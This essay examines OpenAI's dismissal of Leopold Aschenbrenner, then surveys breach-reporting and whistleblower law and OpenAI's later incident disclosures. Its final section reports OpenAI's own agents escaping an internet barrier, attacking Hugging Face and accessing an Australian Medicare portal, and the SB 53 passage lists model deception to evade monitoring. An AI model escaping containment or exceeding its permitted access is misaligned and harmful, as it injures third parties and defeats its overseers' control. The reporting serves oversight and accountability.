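Suppose that sharing the preparedness document would have earned an employee with a clean record only a warning. On Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI's decision would then have worked like this:

| | No earlier warning | Formal warning already on file |
|---|---|---|
| He does not share the preparedness document | He keeps his job | He keeps his job |
| He shares the preparedness document | He gets a warning | OpenAI fires him |

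Aschenbrenner loses his job in only one of the four cases, the one with both the leak and the earlier warning. Each is therefore a but-for cause, meaning he would not have been dismissed without it. Sharing the memo with board members is also a but-for cause, because he would not have received the warning otherwise.

Driving penalties can work in the same way. Suppose a driver has nine points on his licence, gets three more for a minor speeding offence, and loses his licence because the limit is twelve. The authorities can truthfully say that he lost it for speeding, and he can truthfully say that he would still be driving without the earlier nine points. If he should never have received those nine points, he should not have lost his licence. Similarly, if OpenAI was wrong to warn Aschenbrenner, it was wrong to fire him on the basis of that warning, even if the leak was real.

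The argument depends on the bottom-left cell of the table. If OpenAI would have fired anyone for sharing the document, that cell should also show Aschenbrenner losing his job, and the memo made no difference. The only evidence that a warning was the normal penalty is his account of what OpenAI told him.

Calling something a but-for cause of Aschenbrenner's dismissal doesn't settle who was to blame, since OpenAI's decision to hire him was one too. Whether the warning was fair matters much more. Courts have their own tests of causation, which can give a different answer from everyday usage.

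### Could OpenAI's sentence also be true?

Bourgeois's sentence most naturally means that neither Aschenbrenner's security concerns nor his raising them played any part in the decision to dismiss him. If she meant that, either OpenAI never told him what he says it did, or its public statement was wrong.

The sentence could also distinguish between his concerns and how he raised them. OpenAI might have had no objection to a researcher worrying about Chinese spies, but objected to his going to directors or to the tone of the memo. If a warning for that contributed to his dismissal, the company could still say that his concerns had not. Most readers would find this distinction rather fine, because he would still have lost his job partly for telling the board about a risk.

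The words "lead to" are also open to interpretation. The investigation that ended in Aschenbrenner's dismissal found a leak, and OpenAI may take the view that the leak led to his departure and the earlier warning affected only the penalty. This reading corresponds to the authorities' side of the driving example, and it is compatible with everything Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him.

Bourgeois may not have known about a warning, since press officers usually depend on what lawyers and HR staff tell them. If OpenAI wanted to contradict Aschenbrenner, it could have said that neither the memo nor any warning over it played a part in his dismissal. Bourgeois's statement to the newspaper doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's account, though it is risky to read too much into one sentence.

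### Was OpenAI enforcing its confidentiality rules?

If OpenAI was simply enforcing its rules, it should have treated other employees who shared similar documents the same way, whether or not they had annoyed anyone. Izmailov's dismissal and the months of leaks beforehand fit this explanation.

The explanation fits less well with Aschenbrenner's claim that staff constantly sent safety ideas to outside researchers for comment. It also conflicts with the remark about the warning, because a company willing to fire him for the leak alone would not have needed to mention an earlier offence.

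Aschenbrenner allegedly told Alexandr Wang OpenAI's GPU numbers at a holiday party, "just straight out in the open", as one researcher put it to Goldman. The party was presumably in 2023, since he was at the company for only one December. Goldman's sources say the remark surprised a number of people, but she writes that it had nothing to do with his dismissal. The number would have been more sensitive than anything he admits to leaving in the Google Doc on preparedness. If OpenAI's managers knew about the remark and were strictly enforcing confidentiality, it is odd that they built their case on that document.

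Perhaps nobody reported it, or perhaps it never happened, as both men maintain. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false" and said he often discusses trends in AI computing using public information. Both sides could be sincere if colleagues heard him repeat a published estimate and recognised it as close to the real number. He did cite such an estimate to Patel, saying the cluster used for GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 25,000 chips. He attributed the rumour to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry publication.

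OpenAI's records of other leak cases from 2023 and 2024 would nearly settle whether the memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If OpenAI fired employees with clean records for sending drafts to outside researchers, it probably would have fired him without the memo. If it only warned them or did nothing, his claim about the memo becomes much more believable.

### Was it his manner?

Goldman's sources called Aschenbrenner "intense", "scarily smart" and "brash", and some remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. He had already annoyed one powerful person before OpenAI, at the Future Fund. He told Patel that he and Sam Bankman-Fried ended up on bad terms there because he had pointed out that some biosecurity grants were not cost-effective. Bankman-Fried liked those grants because they were cool and flashy. The falling-out hardly counts against Aschenbrenner, since Bankman-Fried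 was later exposed as a fraud, but it suggests that he was ready to tell his bosses things they did not want to hear.

If Aschenbrenner was dismissed for his temperament, one would expect poor appraisals and complaints from before the memo, including some unrelated to security. The promotion he says he received a few months before the dismissal is evidence against this explanation. So is the investigation, because a lawyer would not normally need to ask about an employee's views on AGI to establish that he was abrasive. OpenAI has not publicly given his manner as the reason.

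Goldman's sources also spoke to her roughly eighteen months after he left, when he was rich, famous and running a hedge fund that several of them disliked. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people who worry about AI causing human extinction "basically think he sold out". These circumstances could have made the sources remember an irritating colleague more harshly.

Aschenbrenner's manner is also hard to separate from his message. By his own account, he was annoying partly because he kept bringing up security. A manager tired of hearing about a problem may sincerely believe he objects only to the tone. It would help to know whether OpenAI had ever formally warned someone equally blunt about product design or research priorities. Aschenbrenner's appraisals and promotion paperwork would show what his managers thought of him before they had to justify dismissing him.

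### Was it disloyalty after the board crisis?

If OpenAI fired him for disloyalty, people who had refused to sign the November letter, or who were close to Sutskever, should have fared worse than colleagues with similar records. Aschenbrenner had not signed, and Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Sutskever. The best evidence for this explanation is that the lawyer reportedly asked about the superalignment team's loyalty and what Aschenbrenner was doing during the crisis. Aschenbrenner also told Patel that he had arrived "very excited and aligned" with the company, but that he and OpenAI had since begun to diverge on important issues.

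Aschenbrenner's promotion is again a difficulty, because it seems to have come in the winter after the crisis. Sutskever's support for it shows only what the head of Aschenbrenner's own team thought of him. But somebody presumably had to approve the promotion, and that person either didn't know that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign or didn't mind very much. This objection no longer applies if OpenAI made the decision before mid-November and Aschenbrenner remembers only when it took effect.

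It would help to know how many of the other holdouts OpenAI dismissed, especially compared with how many signers it dismissed.

The lawyer's instructions would be even better evidence. If OpenAI asked the lawyer to find the source of a leak, a question about November could have been routine. If it asked the lawyer to find out which employees had sided with the old board, the explanation would be close to proven. Lawyers' instructions are usually confidential, so they are among the evidence least likely to become public.

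### Was it retaliation for the memo?

If OpenAI was retaliating against Aschenbrenner, it would probably have shown its displeasure soon after the memo reached the board, and later treated him more harshly than others for the same offence. Aschenbrenner says that leadership was displeased within days and that he then received a formal warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare his treatment with that of other employees. Thezvi concludes that if Aschenbrenner's statements are true and complete, the leaking charge was "at best a pretext".

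The promotion also counts against this explanation, as does a talk Aschenbrenner gave at an all-hands meeting. A former employee told Goldman that he first noticed Aschenbrenner at that talk, which previewed themes later published in *Situational Awareness*. A company determined to keep Aschenbrenner quiet would probably not have let him address the whole staff. However, the talk may have come before the memo, or covered the pace of AI progress but not security.

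The remark about the warning also doesn't fit well with the idea of a pretext. Employers who fire someone on a pretext normally hide the real reason, but by Aschenbrenner's account OpenAI told him outright that the memo played a role. That sounds more like HR explaining how it chose the penalty. He says the company told other employees only about the leak, so their explanation would have been less complete than his.

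The earlier warning could still have been retaliation. If leadership warned Aschenbrenner because directors had begun asking awkward questions about security, his dismissal in April 2024 could have followed HR's disciplinary rules exactly and still have resulted from that retaliation. The text of the formal warning is therefore probably the most useful missing document, along with whatever leaders wrote to one another before he received it. A warning for careless handling of a sensitive memo would support OpenAI, while a warning for contacting directors would support Aschenbrenner.

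More than one explanation may be true. Leadership could have resented the memo, the lawyer could have distrusted the superalignment team, and HR could have believed it was applying the confidentiality rules. Aschenbrenner's account could be true even if no one person planned all of it.

### How much is each side's word worth?

Aschenbrenner is the better witness to what OpenAI told him, because he heard it and nothing indicates that Bourgeois was present. Neither can say for certain why the decision-makers dismissed him, since he was absent when they decided and she was speaking on their behalf.

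His claim that OpenAI fired him partly for warning about Chinese espionage did help him, because it made him a much more interesting author on the day he launched both his essays and his investment firm. According to Goldman, the resulting hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. He could not have known in June 2024 that it would do so well, but he had already lined up well-known backers, including the founders of the payments company Stripe.

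Some former colleagues suspect he was preparing the essays and the fund while still at OpenAI. If so, he had more reason to present his departure as punishment for a warning, and turning down the equity was less of a sacrifice. But Goldman reports this only as speculation. He had reportedly met one of Stripe's founders at a dinner in 2021, so the speed with which he found investors after OpenAI does not show that he was raising money while he worked there.

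OpenAI had at least as much reason to present the dismissal favourably. Admitting that a memo to directors had contributed to a researcher's dismissal would have been embarrassing at any time, but particularly in July 2024. In a letter dated 1 July, OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, about the company's restrictive employment agreements. OpenAI's denial also contains very little that anyone could check.

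Aschenbrenner gave details that OpenAI could check against its records, and included several that do not flatter him. This is a fairly good reason to believe he reported the conversation honestly, though he may have misunderstood or misremembered parts of it. It is a weaker reason to believe his interpretation of leadership's motives. Thezvi gave some weight to OpenAI's failure to deny the story in the first week or so, but that argument became much weaker after Bourgeois made her statement to the Times.

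### Why employers say so little

A company that publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct may have to defend the accusation in a defamation case. If he sues over the dismissal, his lawyers will compare the company's public statements with its internal records. Details of an investigation can also identify the colleagues who gave evidence, which makes others less willing to help next time. So even an employer with excellent grounds for a dismissal may say only a sentence or two about it.

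An employer with bad grounds for a dismissal can make the same statement and also cite employee privacy as its reason for saying no more. Outsiders can't tell whether the grounds were good, so a rule meant to protect employees' privacy also lets employers conceal a pretext.

This is especially awkward when the employee wants the facts to come out. Aschenbrenner could let OpenAI release the formal warning with other people's names removed, or publish it himself if he has a copy. He did not offer to do either in the interview, and OpenAI may not have let him keep a copy. A court or regulator could also read the file in private, which would protect his colleagues and mean the public did not have to choose between two short accounts.

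### Has anyone confirmed his account?

Other sources support the outline of his story, including the memo and the leaking allegation. They do not confirm the formal warning or the remark that the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. Transformer, thezvi and Goldman all take his claim about the memo's role from his interview with Patel, so they are not independent sources for it.

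Aschenbrenner says a few dozen former colleagues found the allegations "insane". They could confirm what staff normally shared with outsiders, but not what OpenAI told him in private, unless some of them were there. The lawyer, the HR staff and whoever dismissed him would know, but they probably all owe the company confidentiality.

Former employees have generally had less to fear since May 2024, when OpenAI released them from non-disparagement agreements that had barred them from criticising the company. The release did not free them to publish personnel files, but someone who had seen the warning could now say whether Aschenbrenner's description of it was fair.

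Readers can test his account further against Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, two 2025 books about OpenAI and Altman, and against the exhibits from the *Musk v. OpenAI* trial. A passage that only repeats the podcast would add nothing, but a copy of the warning, or the recollection of someone who took part in the decision, could change the assessment considerably. If the trial record doesn't mention his dismissal, that would mean little, since Musk's lawsuit was not about it.

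### The letters from Congress

Within weeks of the Times article, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman twelve questions in a letter dated 22 July, requesting answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). The letter does not name Aschenbrenner, but three of the questions relate directly to his case.

Question 4 asked whether employees had procedures for raising cybersecurity and safety concerns, how OpenAI dealt with those concerns, and whether any employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity practices. Question 5, which cited the Times report on the breach, asked how OpenAI prevented "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. Question 6 asked whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and provided channels for whistleblowers, as it required its suppliers to do.

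These were good questions, but they did not cover when OpenAI had discovered the breach, what the hacker had read or why the executives had not called the FBI. OpenAI could have answered question 5 fully by describing its defences in July 2024. The second half of question 4, about whether employees had raised concerns, was harder to avoid. OpenAI had told the Times that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns, so the honest answer was yes.

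Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports that he said employees had ways to raise concerns about safety practices. He also promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements with current or former employees unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman a further letter, which quotes more of Kwon's reply (U.S. Senate, 2024). According to the letter, Kwon said that OpenAI had introduced an "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for staff to raise concerns anonymously. He also said that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation against people who raised issues and made clear that they could report to government agencies.

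Kwon therefore answered the questions about procedures and retaliation, at least in general terms. Neither Bloomberg nor Warren and Trahan mention an answer about the breach, Aschenbrenner or whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns. But they were summarising a letter at least six pages long, and may have left out answers to some of these questions.

His answers would not settle Aschenbrenner's case. The Integrity Line did not exist when Aschenbrenner took his memo to board members in 2023, and it opened only about a month before OpenAI fired him. A ban on retaliation would not have stopped the company from warning him if it believed it was punishing him for his manner or for how he handled the memo.

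To find out how the policies worked in practice, Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had formally or informally penalised anyone who used it. The answers would not cover Aschenbrenner, who had gone to directors himself before the line existed. More relevant to him, they also requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022. Those handbooks should show whether OpenAI had a rule in 2023 about employees contacting directors, and whether it already prohibited retaliation when he got his warning.

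In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote mainly about agreements that might stop employees from speaking to regulators. He asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure. He did not mention the breach, but if anyone at OpenAI had asked for permission to report the hacker to the FBI, a complete answer would have had to include that request and the company's decision.

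## What the law required in 2023 and 2024, and what it requires in 2026

OpenAI probably broke no law by keeping the 2023 breach from the police and the public. If the same thing happened in November 2026, the company would probably still have no duty to report it, despite the laws on advanced AI that California and New York have since passed. The dismissal is harder to judge. California protects employees who report illegal conduct, but the weaknesses Aschenbrenner described in his memo may not have been illegal.

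### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone in 2023?

California's breach-notification law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, requires a business to notify residents of the state when an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information. The law defines personal information fairly narrowly, as a name combined with, for example, a Social Security number, medical information, or a card number along with any security code needed to use it. The definition also covers a username or email address combined with a password that opens an online account. A business that has to notify more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general.

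On the reported facts, the breach did not trigger this law, because engineers' notes on how to build GPT-4 are not personal information. But the law protects any Californian, including OpenAI's own staff, and the executives reportedly considered only whether the hacker had taken information about customers or partners. There is no evidence that the hacker took an employee's login details, although people do sometimes paste passwords into work chat. If the hacker did take such details, OpenAI may have owed that employee a formal notice, and an all-staff meeting would not have counted as one.

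The same law probably didn't require OpenAI to announce the ChatGPT bug of March 2023 either, because the bug exposed only the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI told its customers anyway, and one reason to do so was that European law defines personal data much more broadly.

On 26 July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, so it did not cover OpenAI, which was private. Companies also did not have to comply until that December, after the breach.

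It is still illegal for private companies to defraud their investors. If OpenAI had assured a buyer of its shares in 2023 that no outsider had ever breached its systems, it could have been in serious legal trouble. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that saying nothing does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. What OpenAI told investors about the breach is not public, and neither are any contracts that may have required it to inform partners such as Microsoft.

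Breaking into a company's computers is usually a federal crime, but no general federal law required OpenAI to report the breach to the FBI. Concealing someone else's federal felony can be a crime, though courts require an active step, such as lying to investigators, and not just silence. Some defence contractors must report intrusions to the Department of Defense within 72 hours. Congress also passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but CISA did not propose the rule needed to put it into effect until April 2024. Nothing suggests that either duty applied to OpenAI in early 2023.

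OpenAI's silence was therefore lawful on the reported facts, but this counts only modestly in the executives' favour. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for people whose data leaks, investors who lose money and a few sensitive industries. They had not made a rule for a private company whose engineering notes might matter to national security.

### Would OpenAI have to report the same breach now?

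If a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum in November 2026 and again took discussions of its technology but no model weights, the most relevant American law would be the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so GPT-4 alone would not have brought OpenAI under the law in 2023. The law covers the company now because of its later models.

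A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
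- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The theft of forum discussions fits none of these. A catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in damage to property, but the damage has to come from an incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A person reading staff discussions doesn't meet that condition, even though property includes intangible property and OpenAI's secrets may well be worth billions of dollars. The law also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage to property.

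SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft of its most capable model's weights unless the theft led to physical injury or a catastrophe. The law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they are critical safety incidents. A theft of weights does not normally qualify as one until after the injury that an early warning might have prevented.

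Lawmakers chose to require reports only of incidents that result in an injury. A narrow definition has some merit. If companies had to report every unauthorised glimpse of a protected file, officials would receive many trivial reports and would have to store sensitive details of companies' weaknesses. But lawmakers could have avoided most of that by requiring reports only of confirmed copying.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not require anything in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and covers the same four kinds of incident. It gives companies 72 hours to report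 an incident, much less time than SB 53 allows, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

The New York State Senate's earlier text of the act was broader. It counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a company could have had to report such a theft before anybody was hurt. Even that version did not cover a theft of research discussions. The new state office that will receive the reports can still add requirements by regulation.

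The European Union's rules come closest to covering the breach. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this as unauthorised access to, or transfer of, a model's "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by the model or by somebody else.

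The glossary does not define "associated assets", so the term could perhaps cover detailed design notes, although a chat channel open to every employee is hardly secure storage. A bigger obstacle to a reporting duty is that it arises only if the involvement of the company's model "directly or indirectly" led to the breach, or the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. Breaking into Slack without using OpenAI's model does not seem to meet that condition. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, so there is some doubt, but OpenAI probably would not have to report the theft.

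| Rules | Closest definition | Deadline | Recipient | Forum discussions stolen | Weights stolen, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, or changing or copying of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | Not reportable | Not reportable |
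| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the company's model, including unauthorised access to or transfer of its weights or associated assets | Five days from learning of the model's involvement | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Probably not reportable | Reportable |

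An EU report must include the dates on which the incident began and ended, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. OpenAI has published very little of this about the 2023 breach. But such a report would not necessarily have informed the public. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents, and New York's office will do the same starting in 2028. Lawmakers evidently accepted that a company can have good reasons to report an incident to the authorities without making it public.

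Lawmakers and OpenAI have since discussed widening these rules. SB 53 did not cover the cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could "compromise the third party's confidential information" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That could help outsiders whose secrets an AI model steals, but it would not require OpenAI to report a hacker who steals the company's own secrets.

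California passed another AI law that September, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but it adds a new chapter to the Government Code and doesn't change SB 53's definitions. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire outside verifiers every year. The verifiers would check whether each company had followed its own published safety framework and whether the company's statements about catastrophic risk matched their own findings. These checks might expose poor protection of model weights, but the bill wouldn't change which thefts companies have to report.

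### Was the security memo a protected warning?

Employment in California is normally at will, so an employer may dismiss someone for a bad reason, or for no reason, unless a law or contract forbids it. The law generally allowed OpenAI to dismiss Aschenbrenner for being abrasive or for losing its leaders' trust, but not for whistleblowing protected by section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code.

That section protects an employee who reports a problem to a government agency, to somebody with authority over him, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. He must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation, so believing only that his employer is reckless is not enough. If he has reasonable cause, he is protected even if he is wrong about the law.

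The memo probably fails on this point because no law in 2023 specifically required an AI company to protect its model weights or algorithmic secrets from foreign spies, even if the model might one day matter to national defence. A company may leave its own trade secrets poorly guarded. If Aschenbrenner had warned that OpenAI was leaving customers' Social Security numbers on an open server, the law would very likely have protected him, because California requires businesses to take reasonable care of such information.

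His lawyers could still have looked for a law that he reasonably thought OpenAI was breaking. Misleading the public about security can violate consumer protection law, and a nonprofit's managers may break the law if they deceive its directors about a serious risk. The "major security incident" may also have exposed personal information, in a breach that OpenAI was obliged to disclose. But he has not said that the memo accused anyone of breaking the law, and without its text these are only possibilities.

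Sending the memo to directors probably would not have ruled out protection, since a board has authority over a company's employees. It also would not have mattered if the directors already knew about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender told a nightclub's owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The California Supreme Court held that a complaint can be a protected disclosure even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation.

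Section 1102.5 does not protect disclosures to outside researchers, so OpenAI could discipline Aschenbrenner for sharing the preparedness document with them, whatever it contained.

### How a court would treat what OpenAI allegedly told him

If a court did find the memo protected, Aschenbrenner would have a much better case. The test comes from *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), another California Supreme Court decision. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG. He said his supervisor had told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy them back from a retailer. He complained to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later fired him, saying his sales were poor.

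The court held that an employee like Lawson must show that his protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even without that activity. The employee does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

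The second step resembles the but-for question, but the burden of proof is on the employer and the standard is higher. Imagine that the jurors find that the memo played a part but think there is a 60% chance OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner for the leak anyway. If he had to prove that the memo was a but-for cause, he would lose, because they put the chance that it was at only 40%. Under *Lawson* he would win, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. (Courts do not put an exact figure on that standard, but it means roughly "highly probable".)

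Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". If a jury believed him, that remark would be strong evidence that the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. It would also make OpenAI's defence very difficult, because the company would have to show that it would have fired him for the leak alone, and the remark suggests it would only have warned him. OpenAI could still dispute his memory of the conversation or point to how it had handled similar leaks.

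He later said he was fired because of the formal warning. The legal significance of this depends on why OpenAI warned him. If it was for making a protected report, OpenAI could hardly call the warning an independent reason for firing him. The warning could count as a legitimate reason if it was for something else, such as sending a sensitive document insecurely.

Since January 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the employee's protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Aschenbrenner's dismissal probably came more than 90 days after he sent the memo, too late for the presumption to apply. The formal warning seems to have followed the memo more quickly, but it came in 2023, before the presumption existed.

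All of this depends on whether the memo was protected. If it was not, OpenAI could admit everything Aschenbrenner says about the dismissal and probably still win under section 1102.5. His weak legal position is therefore no reason to doubt his account. It also does not show that the company treated him fairly, because an employer that punishes someone for warning directors of a serious but lawful risk is still suppressing the warning.

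### Would SB 53 protect the same memo today?

Under SB 53, which was partly meant for employees in this position, they no longer have to show that the employer broke a law. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting what he reasonably believes is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself.

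The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Aschenbrenner had no responsibility for security, but the list of incidents includes loss of control and deception by models, and his team was trying to find ways to control future AI systems. He could reasonably argue that this made him a covered employee. OpenAI could answer that researching future systems did not make him responsible for the risks of existing ones. An engineer in another department who noticed the same weakness would have a weaker claim.

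The danger he reported would also have to be one the law covers. Stolen weights could qualify if it was foreseeable that whoever had them would use the model to make a biological weapon capable of killing more than 50 people. That argument would have been weak for GPT-4 but is much more plausible for 2026 models. It is harder to make for stolen algorithmic secrets, because the thief would first have to build their own model. A general fear that China will overtake the United States in AI does not qualify.

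An employee today may find it easier to get legal protection, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders and insiders. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was not following its framework could report a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 could protect him even if he was not a covered employee. Weak security that was not illegal in 2023 may therefore be illegal now, at least for weights. SB 53 does not require the framework to cover algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought were in greater danger.

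The statute would probably protect an employee who sent the memo to directors, but the California Legislature could have made this clearer. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, "a person with authority over the covered employee", or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem. A director who also ran the employee's team, as Sutskever did, plainly had authority over him. An outside director manages no employees directly, and a company could argue that he has authority only when the board acts together. The better reading is that directors have authority over the chief executive's employees because they can remove the chief executive.

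SB 53 also gives covered employees a safer way to reach the board. A large developer has to let them report such dangers anonymously and send them monthly updates on its investigation. It also has to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee who used this channel would not have to decide whether to bypass his managers, but the board might not see his report for up to three months, which is a long time for an urgent security problem.

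If the company retaliates, SB 53 applies the same contributing-factor test as *Lawson*. The employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct is deterring other covered employees from using their rights. An employee who wins may recover legal fees. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section for employees.

The EU's code offers less. The European Commission's text gives a policy of not retaliating as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, but only for people who provide information to the authorities. It doesn't mention directors. The experts who led the drafting acknowledged gaps in existing legal protections and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated whistleblower channel.

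### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. Grassley's bill fits the security memo much better than any law in force. It would protect employees who report a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. They could report it to the authorities, a supervisor or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They would not have to show that the failure was illegal or could cause a catastrophe.

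The bill would let employees who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and, if it took too long to decide, go to court. They could win their jobs back and twice their lost pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of November 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. Even if it became law, it would be unlikely to help Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024.

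### Has Aschenbrenner brought a claim?

No lawsuit or official complaint by Aschenbrenner over his dismissal has become public. He may have made a claim in private arbitration or settled one confidentially, though nothing suggests this. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements in July 2024 were anonymous, so whether he was one of them is not publicly known.

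His apparent decision not to sue is little evidence of whether his account is true. He would have had to argue that a memo about lawful but weak security was a protected report. He was also busy with a successful investment fund, and a lawsuit could have given OpenAI's lawyers access to his private messages. Employees usually have three years to sue under section 1102.5, so he probably has until about April 2027.

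## OpenAI's later incident disclosures and dismissals, 2025 to 2026

Because little is on record from 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's critics often argue from what the company did later. It disclosed several more security incidents in 2025 and 2026, and around the start of October 2026 it fired three safety researchers after a leak investigation. If OpenAI habitually hides bad news and punishes people who pass it on, it is more likely to have done so when Aschenbrenner worked there.

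### How quickly did OpenAI disclose later incidents?

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI learned of it | Whom it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 breach, for comparison | Early 2023 | Not public | Staff in April 2023, and the board; never the FBI or the public until the Times reported it in July 2024 |
| Data exposure at Mixpanel, a supplier | Found by Mixpanel on 9 November 2025 | Date of first warning not public; received the stolen data set on 25 November | Customers and the public, from 26 November |
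| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July, by its own account | The public, on 21 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | The Australian government, on 10 September |

Mixpanel's software recorded how people used the website where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. An intruder copied some of those customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations from Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI disclosed this quickly, a day after Mixpanel sent it the data, according to the dates in its notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*. However, OpenAI may have known for up to two weeks that Mixpanel was investigating. The disclosure fits the company's reported rule of announcing incidents that involve customers' data. It also fits a less flattering rule of announcing what people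 will find out anyway, since Mixpanel had other clients who might have disclosed the breach first.

In the Hugging Face case, the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that can work for long periods without human direction. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. In its technical report that August, OpenAI said it had discovered this only the day before acknowledging it.

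But OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble, which Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, described in a letter to Altman on 2 September. The agents first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet on 26 May, according to Casar (2026), and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. Each time, OpenAI let the tests continue. This would be wilful ignorance if somebody suspected what was happening and chose not to look, but ordinary carelessness if nobody read the alerts or an engineer misjudged them.

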